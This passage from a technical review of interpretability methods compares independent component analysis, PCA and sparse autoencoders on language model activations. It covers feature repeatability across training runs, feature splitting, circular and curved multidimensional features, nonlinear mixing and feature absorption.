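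Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they increased the number of features or allowed more to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Very small dictionaries can be much more repeatable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), researchers trained a 15-feature SAE five times and found that 93.3% of features matched between runs, at the same cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

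The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave fairly similar reconstruction, but only 2% of the features matched by a standard like Paulo and Belrose's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. The study varied the amount of data rather than the seed, but it shows that two SAEs can perform similarly with mostly different features.

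### The case that consistency can be raised

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency between runs and should measure it routinely. They matched features one to one between runs and averaged the absolute cosine similarities of the matched decoder directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, averaged 0.80.

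The 0.80 is the average similarity of matched pairs, not the share of features that both fits found. An average of 0.80 is possible with anywhere from a third to all of the pairs above 0.7. It is also a best case, since Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Still, 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most features had at least a moderately close partner.

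Features that were active more often were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. A language model also rated the descriptions of a pair as more similar when the pair's directions were more similar, which suggests that similarity in direction reflects what the features respond to.

Song and colleagues base part of their argument on Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. TopK SAEs meet one of its conditions because they limit the number of active features. However, they do not reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem does not guarantee that two runs will find the same features.

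Their simulations show why agreement between runs differs from accuracy. When an SAE had 160 features for 80 true sources, its features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Several learned features could match the same source, and the matching features differed between runs. When an SAE had 80 features for 800 sources, the similarity was 0.75 to the true directions and 0.60 between runs.

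The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did.

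| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard (L1) | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The standard SAEs reconstruct less accurately, but this can't fully explain their stability. The SAEs in the second and third rows explain almost the same share of the variance, and the standard SAE is still clearly more stable. Inactive features may explain part of the disagreement. Many features in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs were rarely active. Such features receive little training, so they may stay near their random starting directions. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that updates inactive features.

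### What the unstable features are

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these SAEs were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for the difference in frequency. Their descriptions tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. More training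 reduced the share of features that were unstable, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

One explanation is that some features share a small subspace in which many sets of directions work about equally well. The researchers tested this in a simulation with 32 dimensions, where 80 sources had ordinary directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. PCA has the same ambiguity when two components have equal variance.

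In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another. But the effective dimension of this subspace was about 60% of that of the full space, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction. The simulation shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it causes most of the instability in real SAEs.

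Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, yet their descriptions could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random networks. Repeatability therefore provides information that interpretability scores don't. The low stability is a little surprising if SAEs on random networks mainly recover word identities, because words do not change between runs. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 features, so each run may have represented a different selection of tokens.

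Researchers can also use the differences between runs to build a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Selecting features this way makes the dictionary more repeatable, but it would discard a feature like the one for Supreme Court citations if few other runs found it.

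### Feature splitting and canonical units

Two SAEs can also find different features because one is set to learn more of them. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ASCII text. All four are reasonable categories, so the split doesn't mean the smaller SAE was wrong.

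In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives the "right" features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

One test of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add features to it from a larger SAE. A feature that lowers the reconstruction error carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information it already had. This test found both kinds of feature in SAEs for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 features, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

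Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that larger SAEs combine features as well as splitting them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

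The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features over separate colour and shape features. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both are present at strength 1, their codes add up to an L1 penalty of 2. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 needs a code of only √2, or about 1.41. But the nine features are not independent, because a blue square can't also be a red circle. If colour and shape vary independently, a method that optimised for independence would instead favour separate features for each.

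To test whether features were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This suggests that the feature is not atomic, but the second SAE might also find a shared "scientist" direction if "Einstein" were a single unit whose direction happened to be close to those of other scientists.

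"Einstein", "scientist" and "famous person" are all human categories, so a feature doesn't have to be atomic for people to recognise it. But the size of the dictionary affects which categories a test finds. A test that looks for "scientist" might favour a small SAE, while one that looks for individual scientists might favour a large one.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for a given task. Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than a definitive list. Barez and colleagues likewise describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, and they advise researchers to report stability across seeds. Song and colleagues are more optimistic, but their results concern only uniqueness at a given dictionary size. Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that the features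 were complete or atomic.

### What ICA's limit on components settles

ICA finds at most one component per dimension, so it can't split categories indefinitely, and researchers who always keep every dimension don't have to choose a dictionary size. But the network's designers choose the number of dimensions, and there is no reason for it to equal the number of sources. If there are fewer sources than dimensions, some components will contain only noise, as Musil and Mareček point out, and if there are more, ICA must omit or mix some sources.

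Researchers can also keep fewer components, as Liu and Han did for layers that failed to converge, so the level of detail can depend on how hard a layer is to fit.

The limit also doesn't determine which distinctions get their own component. In Musil and Mareček's embeddings of news and parliamentary text, years, percentages and basketball scores each had a separate component. A component for people in the same embeddings did not separate them by gender, but one in embeddings of Wikipedia text did. The components therefore depend on the text as well as the method.

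### Comparing the repeatability of ICA and SAEs

None of these studies measured how repeatable ICA and SAEs are on the same activations. Li and colleagues' 39% for English is not comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the first is the share of clusters from ten runs on word embeddings that passed a quality score, and the second is the share of features that two runs on an MLP layer had in common.

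A direct test of ICA against SAEs would need to use dictionaries of the same size, because smaller SAEs tend to agree more between runs. Otherwise, if ICA turned out to be more repeatable, researchers couldn't tell whether the reason was its search for independent components or its smaller number of features.

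## Where linear mixing fails

PCA, ICA and sparse dictionary learning all treat an activation as a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by one number. Some theorems give reason to expect trained networks to work this way. But researchers have found features that need several numbers and features that lie on curves, and there are some signs that features combine in ways no sum can express.

### Theorems that favour linear mixing

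Many networks predict an output y from an input x by giving y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a learned vector for the candidate token y. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that for a large family of predictive models, the predictions determine f up to a linear map.

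For models of the form above, the core of the argument is short. Suppose a second network, with functions f* and g*, gives exactly the same probabilities. For any two outputs y and y₀, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must then be the same in both networks:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f*(x)·(g*(y) − g*(y₀)).

If the activations have d dimensions, d of these equations are enough to calculate f*(x) from f(x), provided the differences g*(y) − g*(y₀) are linearly independent. The solution is f*(x) = Bf(x), with the same matrix B for every input. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the independence condition is easy to meet. The requirement that two separately trained networks give exactly the same probabilities is much harder to meet.

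This result relates two networks only to each other, but *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) relates a classifier's representation to the factors that produced the data. Its theorem assumes that these factors are points on a sphere, clustered around one centre per class, and that an unknown one-to-one function turns them into inputs. Under these assumptions, a classifier at the global optimum of its training loss represents the factors up to a linear map.

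If these assumptions hold, the network has already undone the nonlinear part of the problem, leaving x = As, which ICA was designed to solve. ICA should also return the same components for two networks that differ only by an invertible matrix B, just as random linear transformations hardly affected its results on word embeddings. This fits Yamagiwa and colleagues' finding that ICA axes matched across models better than PCA axes, although their models did not make identical predictions.

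The argument above applies to the activation that feeds directly into the prediction, whereas most interpretability work studies earlier layers. The theorems also do not establish that the factors are independent. The coordinates of a point on a sphere, for example, cannot be independent, because their squares must add up to a fixed total. A linear map can stretch a circle into an ellipse but cannot straighten it into a line, so a circular factor stays curved.

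### Features that need more than one number

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that no single direction can represent. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second. A feature that cannot be split either way is irreducible.

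Days of the week seem to be irreducible. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Suppose the days are evenly spaced and equally common, and scale the circle so that each coordinate has variance 1. The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because their squares always add up to 2, however the axes are rotated. The excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction in the plane, so a search based on kurtosis cannot single out any direction.

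Most tokens in real text are not days of the week, so the weekday coordinates are usually near zero. This gives them heavy tails, which could lead ICA to the right plane, but its choice of two axes within that plane would still be arbitrary. If one axis happened to point at Monday, its values would be lowest for Thursday and Friday, a pair few people would recognise as a category.

An SAE has a different problem because its codes cannot be negative. It needs at least three directions to cover a plane, and the L1 penalty is lower when it uses more. The table gives the average L1 penalty for exactly reconstructing points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1.

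| Evenly spaced directions | 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | 1.65 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

With seven directions for seven points, each day can have its own direction and a penalty of exactly 1. An SAE is therefore likely to return features such as "Monday" and "Tuesday". These are human categories, but no feature represents "day of the week", and the list of features doesn't show that Tuesday comes after Monday.

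Engels and colleagues used this tendency to find the circles. They grouped SAE features whose directions had high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components of the result. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for days of the week, months, and the years of the twentieth century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured how strongly the whole feature was present.

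Engels and colleagues also scored each group automatically. One of their two scores is the mutual information that remains between a plane's axes after rotating them to minimize it. ICA chooses axes in a similar way, so a high score means that its approach fails in that plane. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three they had already identified by eye ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two scores combined. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no clear interpretation, and Engels and colleagues do not know whether this is because irreducible features are rare or because their method misses them.

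### What models do with the weekday circle

A circle in the activations does not necessarily affect the model's behaviour. Engels and colleagues tested whether it does, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts.

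In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, a circle from that layer's SAE features worked nearly as well as a circle fitted to the prompts. The SAE circle also worked in layer 6, where the circle fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect. So the models use information in the plane.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps round the circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this prompt into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had calculated the sum in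 layer 18.

The calculation in layer 18 also uses features with more than one dimension. The model represents the sum by its position on several circles, with periods such as 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 occupy the same point. Feucht and colleagues' result therefore changes which circles matter for the calculation, but each of these features still needs more than one number to describe it.

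Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, as if the circle represented time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large movement outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

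Sentences that were uncertain about the day did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days, and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the final weekday in excerpts of web text with each of the other days. After they subtracted the average effect of each excerpt, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

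If the plane contains only seven spokes, the weekday feature may be reducible by Engels and colleagues' strict definition. Activations for Monday would all lie on one line, and no other day would be active at the same time. The plane would resemble the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, in which five one-dimensional features shared two dimensions. An SAE with one feature per day would describe it well, while ICA would fail because there are more sources than dimensions.

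This conclusion may not extend to other concepts. A week has only seven days, so finding seven clusters is not very surprising. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for future work.

### Looking for subspaces instead of directions

Independent subspace analysis adapts ICA to features that need several numbers. It sorts the coordinates into groups and requires only that the groups be independent of one another. Coordinates in the same group can depend on each other in any way. With m groups, the quantity to minimise is

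H(group 1) + … + H(group m) − H(all coordinates),

where H is entropy. If every group has one coordinate, this is ICA's mutual information.

A group of two coordinates would be enough for the weekday circle. The distance from the centre would show how strongly the feature is present, and the angle would show which day it represents. The rotation within the group would remain undetermined, but this would not matter because people could label the angles afterwards. However, the method requires the number of coordinates in each group as an input.

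In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) learned such groups from language models without labels. Their method rotates the activations and divides the new coordinates into groups. It then adjusts the rotation so that, within each group, every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour.

The distance to the nearest neighbour is a rough measure of entropy, because points that fill a space evenly have no very close neighbours. As in ICA, a rotation leaves the total entropy unchanged, so reducing the entropy of the groups also reduces the dependence between them. Huang and Hahn set the group sizes by starting with small groups and merging any two whose mutual information stays high.

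They tested the method on GPT-2 Small using five pieces of information that earlier researchers had traced through the model, such as the identity of the previous token. For each one, they replaced the contents of one group at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is near 1 if one group causes almost all the change and 0 if every group causes the same amount.

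| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn's groups | 0.71 |
| Groups of similar SAE features | 0.56 |
| PCA, largest components in the smallest group | 0.38 |
| PCA, largest components in the largest group | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

The lead over PCA is large, but these results are for the best of several settings, which Huang and Hahn chose using the same tests. The baselines also had to use the group sizes that their method had found. Even so, the groups of SAE features did better than their method on two of the five tests before adjustments for group size and variance. Huang and Hahn did not test ICA, so the results do not show whether grouping its components would have worked as well.

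The groups often corresponded to questions one might ask about a text. For one occurrence of the word "a" in GPT-2 Small, four groups held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. These groups are broader than typical SAE features. A single group holds the previous token, while an SAE might have separate features for "the previous token is *under*" and for many other previous tokens.

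The smallest groups had 32 dimensions, so the method could not have isolated a plane such as the one containing the weekday circle. It also assumes that the groups are perpendicular to one another. Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the small groups.

### Features that lie on curves

For a quantity with many ordered values, the points may trace a long curve that twists through several dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied text with a fixed line width, where the model has to predict each line break. To do this, it must track how many characters are already on the current line, although its input is tokens of varying length, not characters.

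In a PCA of the average activations for each count from 1 to 150, six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve within those six dimensions. Replacing the part of an activation in this six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count was enough to change the model's decision about breaking the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

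Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use up too many dimensions. Placing all the counts along one line would use only one, but neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through six dimensions separates them better and still uses few dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined a sparse dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these tracked the character count, each over its own range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten were active, and together the ten reconstructed the curve closely. A person can easily understand the category "number of characters so far in this line", but no single feature in the dictionary represents it. The researchers call this fragmentation "a kind of complexity tax".

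PCA did better here because the researchers already knew what to look for. They averaged the activations by character count, which removed most of the variation other than the curve. There is no reason to expect PCA on ordinary activations to return these six dimensions as a group.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the same fragmentation when they studied concepts such as temperature, colour, age and years with five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs used many more features to represent a curve than the subspace containing it had dimensions, and several features often covered the same stretch. Some of the features for years tracked the decade, and others tracked the last digit and so were active every ten years. In principle, a few features could have spanned the subspace instead, all of them active along the whole curve.

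SAEs trained from different seeds may disagree partly because a curve can be divided into overlapping pieces in many equally good ways, and each run may produce a different division. Gerasimov and colleagues saw something similar in their simulation when many sources shared a plane. Bhalla and colleagues offer the explanation as a consequence of their geometric account but did not test it by comparing seeds.

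Grouping the pieces afterwards is possible but unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues took the three features most closely tied to each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tested which similarity measures grouped them correctly. Measures based on how often features were active together worked best. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, failed. Neighbouring pieces of a curve need not point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues may have missed many multidimensional features.

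### Whether curves use up an SAE's features

If an SAE can always reduce its loss a little by dividing a common curve more finely, it might do so instead of learning rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving n SAE features to one curved feature reduces its loss in proportion to n^−β. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

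- If α is smaller than β, the number of different features found grows in proportion to the size N of the SAE.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so an ever larger share of the SAE goes to common curves.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. These values are plausible in some cases. Michaud and colleagues estimate that α is between 0.5 and 0.7, based on how often the features of two public SAEs are active, and they measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million different ones.

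The problem disappeared when the artificial data was more realistic. The points on each sphere had all been the same distance from the centre, but real features can vary in strength. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, extra features stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

The encoder is probably responsible. An SAE feature can respond to only a short arc of a circle if its reading must exceed a threshold. But a threshold that selects a short arc at distance 1 selects a wider one at distance 2. Full sparse coding does not use fixed thresholds, so it could still benefit from finer divisions. If this is right, the encoder's limits help prevent waste here, although they cause errors elsewhere.

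Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in Gemma 2 2B. An SAE that divided a curve very finely would have many features with nearly identical directions, but the team found few. In one SAE they examined, every near-duplicate had a neighbour that was never active. They leave open whether curves crowd out other features in practice. Bhalla and colleagues' results show that SAEs use more features than necessary on curves, but not that SAEs miss rarer features as a result.

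### Why independence cannot undo nonlinear mixing

The circles and curves above still lie in linear subspaces, and an activation can still be a sum of contributions from different subspaces. Linear mixing would fail more seriously if the activation were a nonlinear mixture x = f(s), where the contribution of one source depends on the others. Independence alone would not be enough to identify the sources of such a mixture. Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that there are always invertible functions of x, linear or not, whose outputs are independent, and that most of them do not recover the sources.

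With height and weight as the two measurements, the first output of their construction is a person's height percentile in the whole population, and the second is the person's weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. The second output is spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every height, so it is independent of the first. The two percentiles together determine height and weight, so no information is lost.

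The same procedure works in the other order, taking the percentile of weight first and then the percentile of height among people of the same weight. This gives a different pair of independent outputs, and independence is no reason to prefer either pair. The procedure extends to more measurements by taking each percentile among cases that match on all the earlier measurements. It works for any continuous data, whatever produced them, so finding independent outputs is no evidence of having found the sources.

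Even knowing that the true sources are independent is not enough to recover them when the mixing may be nonlinear. One can rescale each source nonlinearly until its distribution is Gaussian and then rotate the results by any angle. The rotated variables are still independent, but each is now a mixture of the sources. ICA avoids this problem only because it is limited to linear maps, which usually cannot turn non-Gaussian sources into Gaussian ones.

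In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that the sources can become identifiable again if researchers also observe an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The sources must be independent once u is known, and their distributions must change enough with u. If each of n sources has a distribution with k adjustable parameters, the theorem requires nk + 1 sufficiently different values of u. It also assumes that the mixing is one-to-one and that the distributions belong to a particular family. Under further conditions, the sources can be recovered up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

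Two Gaussian sources show why a changing distribution helps. When both have variance 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives another independent pair. Suppose that for a second value of u, the first source has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated pair is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the pair is no longer independent. Only the true sources are independent for both values of u.

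Roeder and colleagues built their theorem on this line of work, using the outputs that a network learns to predict as the extra information. To apply nonlinear ICA directly to a language model's activations, researchers would have to choose a variable u, such as a document's topic, and argue that the sources are independent once the topic is known. That is a strong claim for language, because grammar and meaning link many features within any topic.

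### Interactions between features and unexplained error

SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2, this part was between 11% and 17% of the variance. Nonlinear mixing could be the cause, but so could linear features too rare for the dictionary to include, or encoder errors.

The SAE's reconstruction error is partly systematic. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) describes a test by Wes Gurnee that replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how far the model's predictions shift. The shift was 2 to 4.5 times as large as for random errors of the same size. Claflin repeated the test on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, and found a ratio of about 3. SAEs therefore leave out something the model uses, but the test doesn't show what it is.

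Claflin suspected that the missing part included interactions between features. "Surprise" might combine with "birthday" to produce joy, and with "diagnosis" to produce anxiety. To look for these interactions, he trained an SAE with 50,000 features and a second model to predict the SAE's error from the feature values. The second model had a linear part, which gave each feature a separate contribution, and a nonlinear part, which used products of pairs of features.

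The second model reduced the error by 23.4%, but the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction, so products of features removed only about 1% of the original error. The linear part is not evidence against linear mixing, because it is equivalent to changing the SAE's writing directions. Much of its gain may come from partly making up for features that Claflin removed for the comparison. He reports an error of 0.136 for the SAE as trained, but the comparison kept only its 250 most active features and started from an error of 0.367.

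Training both parts together with the SAE reduced the error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE. In Gurnee's test, the linear part alone lowered the shift in the model's predictions by 50.9%, and both parts together lowered it by 51.9%. The nonlinear part alone lowered it by 8.6%, so most of its effect overlapped with that of the linear part.

Claflin also found a component of the nonlinear part whose effect on the model's choice of words depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). He had picked this component from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the same two properties, so the result needs confirmation on new examples. The study covers only one layer of one model, and it gives little reason to think that products of pairs explain much of the error, but it doesn't rule out more complicated interactions.

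A small reconstruction error does not prove that mixing is linear. A full set of PCA or ICA components reconstructs activations exactly even when they lie on a circle or come from a nonlinear mixture. An SAE with enough features can approximate any curve with short straight pieces. Reconstruction error measures how much of the activation a dictionary captures, but not whether the dictionary splits it into the right features.

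### Whether linear features are good enough

Practitioners might reply that one-dimensional linear features are good enough for most purposes, and the evidence mostly supports this for detecting whether a concept is present. For example, one feature per weekday is enough to detect a mention of Tuesday. Even on Claude's twisting curve, Gurnee and colleagues found that a single linear combination of the activation's coordinates accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985).

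Gurnee and colleagues found the linear combination by fitting it to known counts, but a method without labels might never return it. If counts are spread fairly evenly over their range, their distribution has light tails, and the L1 penalty favours mixtures over the light-tailed sources themselves. The sparse dictionary returned ten overlapping count ranges instead of the linear combination.

Single features are less suitable for changing a model's behaviour. To move the character count from 42 to 60, one would have to lower some features and raise others by the right amounts. Raising one feature alone would push the activation off the curve, to a point that ordinary text never produces. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why steering with single SAE features is often unreliable. Linear methods can still work if they act on a whole subspace. Gurnee and colleagues' successful intervention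 used six dimensions, and Engels and colleagues' used two.

How much this matters depends on how common such features are, which nobody knows. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, but their similarity measure can miss them. Bhalla and colleagues found many, but they deliberately chose concepts that vary continuously. One direction may be enough for a concept that is simply present or absent, such as whether a passage is in Turkish. Dates, quantities, colours and positions are more likely to need several. A test that scores features one at a time would not count finding the right subspace as a success.

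## Where independence and non-Gaussianity fail

Even if every activation is a sum of fixed directions, Comon's theorem guarantees recovery by ICA only if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Human categories are often not independent, since every dog is an animal and text about food often mentions drink. Some, such as how formal a passage is, may also be nearly Gaussian.

### Dependence left after ICA

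ICA looks for the most independent components that a linear map can give, but these may still depend on one another. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured how much dependence remains in 300-dimensional word embeddings. For each pair of components Sᵢ and Sⱼ, they calculated

average(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²).

This value equals 1 if the two components are independent. It was 1.93 between a component with top words such as "dishes" and "sauce" and one with top words such as "beer" and "ale". Between the "dishes" component and one for statesmen and philosophers, it was 0.99. The dependence between the food and beer components is fairly mild compared with the value of 9.5 for the 45-degree mixture of two usually silent sources.

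A few words can contribute a lot to this average. The average was 2.3 for components about DNA and acids, but the product for the word "ribose" was 3,756. Ribose is a sugar found in RNA, so it belongs to both subjects.

Oyama and colleagues tested whether dependent components are related in meaning by showing GPT-4o mini the top five words of each component. For each of 100 components, the model judged whether the component most dependent on it or a random one from the least dependent 30% was closer in meaning. It chose the most dependent component in 69% of comparisons and the random one in 27%. When the fifth most dependent component was used instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The dependence measure is therefore only a loose guide to whether components are related in meaning.

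They also linked the most strongly dependent components into a tree. It connected the components for spacecraft, aircraft and ships, which a person might group as "vehicles". The study covered only one kind of word embedding.

Dependence does not necessarily lead ICA to the wrong directions. Take two sources with variance 1 and the same average fourth power M, and let D be the average of s₁²s₂². If their signs are random, a projection at angle t from the first source has

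average(y⁴) = M − 2 cos²t sin²t (M − 3D).

The source axes still have the highest kurtosis as long as D is below M/3. For the usually silent sources, M is 20, so a kurtosis-based search would not choose the mixtures until D reached about 6.7. For nearly Gaussian sources with an M of 3.5, that limit is only 1.17. Mild dependence is therefore much more likely to make ICA choose mixtures when the sources are nearly Gaussian than when they are heavy-tailed.

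### Correlated categories

That calculation assumes the sources are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, ICA cannot return both, however heavy their tails, because whitening forces the components to be uncorrelated.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, tested this on pictures of geometric shapes that varied in six known ways, including floor colour, background colour and object size. They trained a classifier with a six-dimensional embedding and tried to recover the six factors from that embedding. Their score reaches its maximum of 1 when the components predict the factors one-to-one. They then made floor and background colour increasingly correlated.

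| Correlation between the two colours | ICA | PCA | Disjoint mechanism analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Stronger | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Strongest | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Correlating a single pair of factors halved ICA's score and put it below PCA's, which was rare. ICA's score rose again at the strongest correlation, probably because the two factors, both colours, then behaved almost like one. In a second experiment, with four kinds of autoencoder and three correlated pairs, ICA still beat PCA in nine of the twelve combinations.

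Leemann and colleagues introduced disjoint mechanism analysis, which looks for components that depend on separate regions of the image and does not use the distribution of the factors. Floor colour and background colour affect different pixels even if they often match, so correlation does not undermine the method in principle. The method is harder to apply to language, where tone and topic, for example, can depend on the same words.

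### When one category implies another

Implication is an extreme form of dependence. Suppose a network adds a direction A to the activation for every animal and a perpendicular direction B for every dog, both of length 1. If 10% of tokens refer to animals and 2% refer to dogs, the two categories have a correlation of 0.43, so ICA cannot return both. But the same activations can also be written as

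(animal) A + (dog) B = (animal other than a dog) A + (dog)(A + B),

where each category in brackets is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The two categories on the right have a correlation of only −0.04, and their mutual information is 0.002 bits, compared with 0.069 for "animal" and "dog". A search for independent components would therefore favour "dog" and "animal other than a dog". No single component would stand for "animal".

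Sparsity favours the same split. Each dog has an L1 penalty of 2 with separate features for "animal" and "dog", but √2, or about 1.41, with a single direction of length 1 along A + B, as for the blue square. Other animals have a penalty of 1 either way, so the average penalty over all tokens falls from 0.120 to 0.108.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in SAEs and called it feature absorption. A general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should, and a more specific feature supplies the general feature's direction instead.

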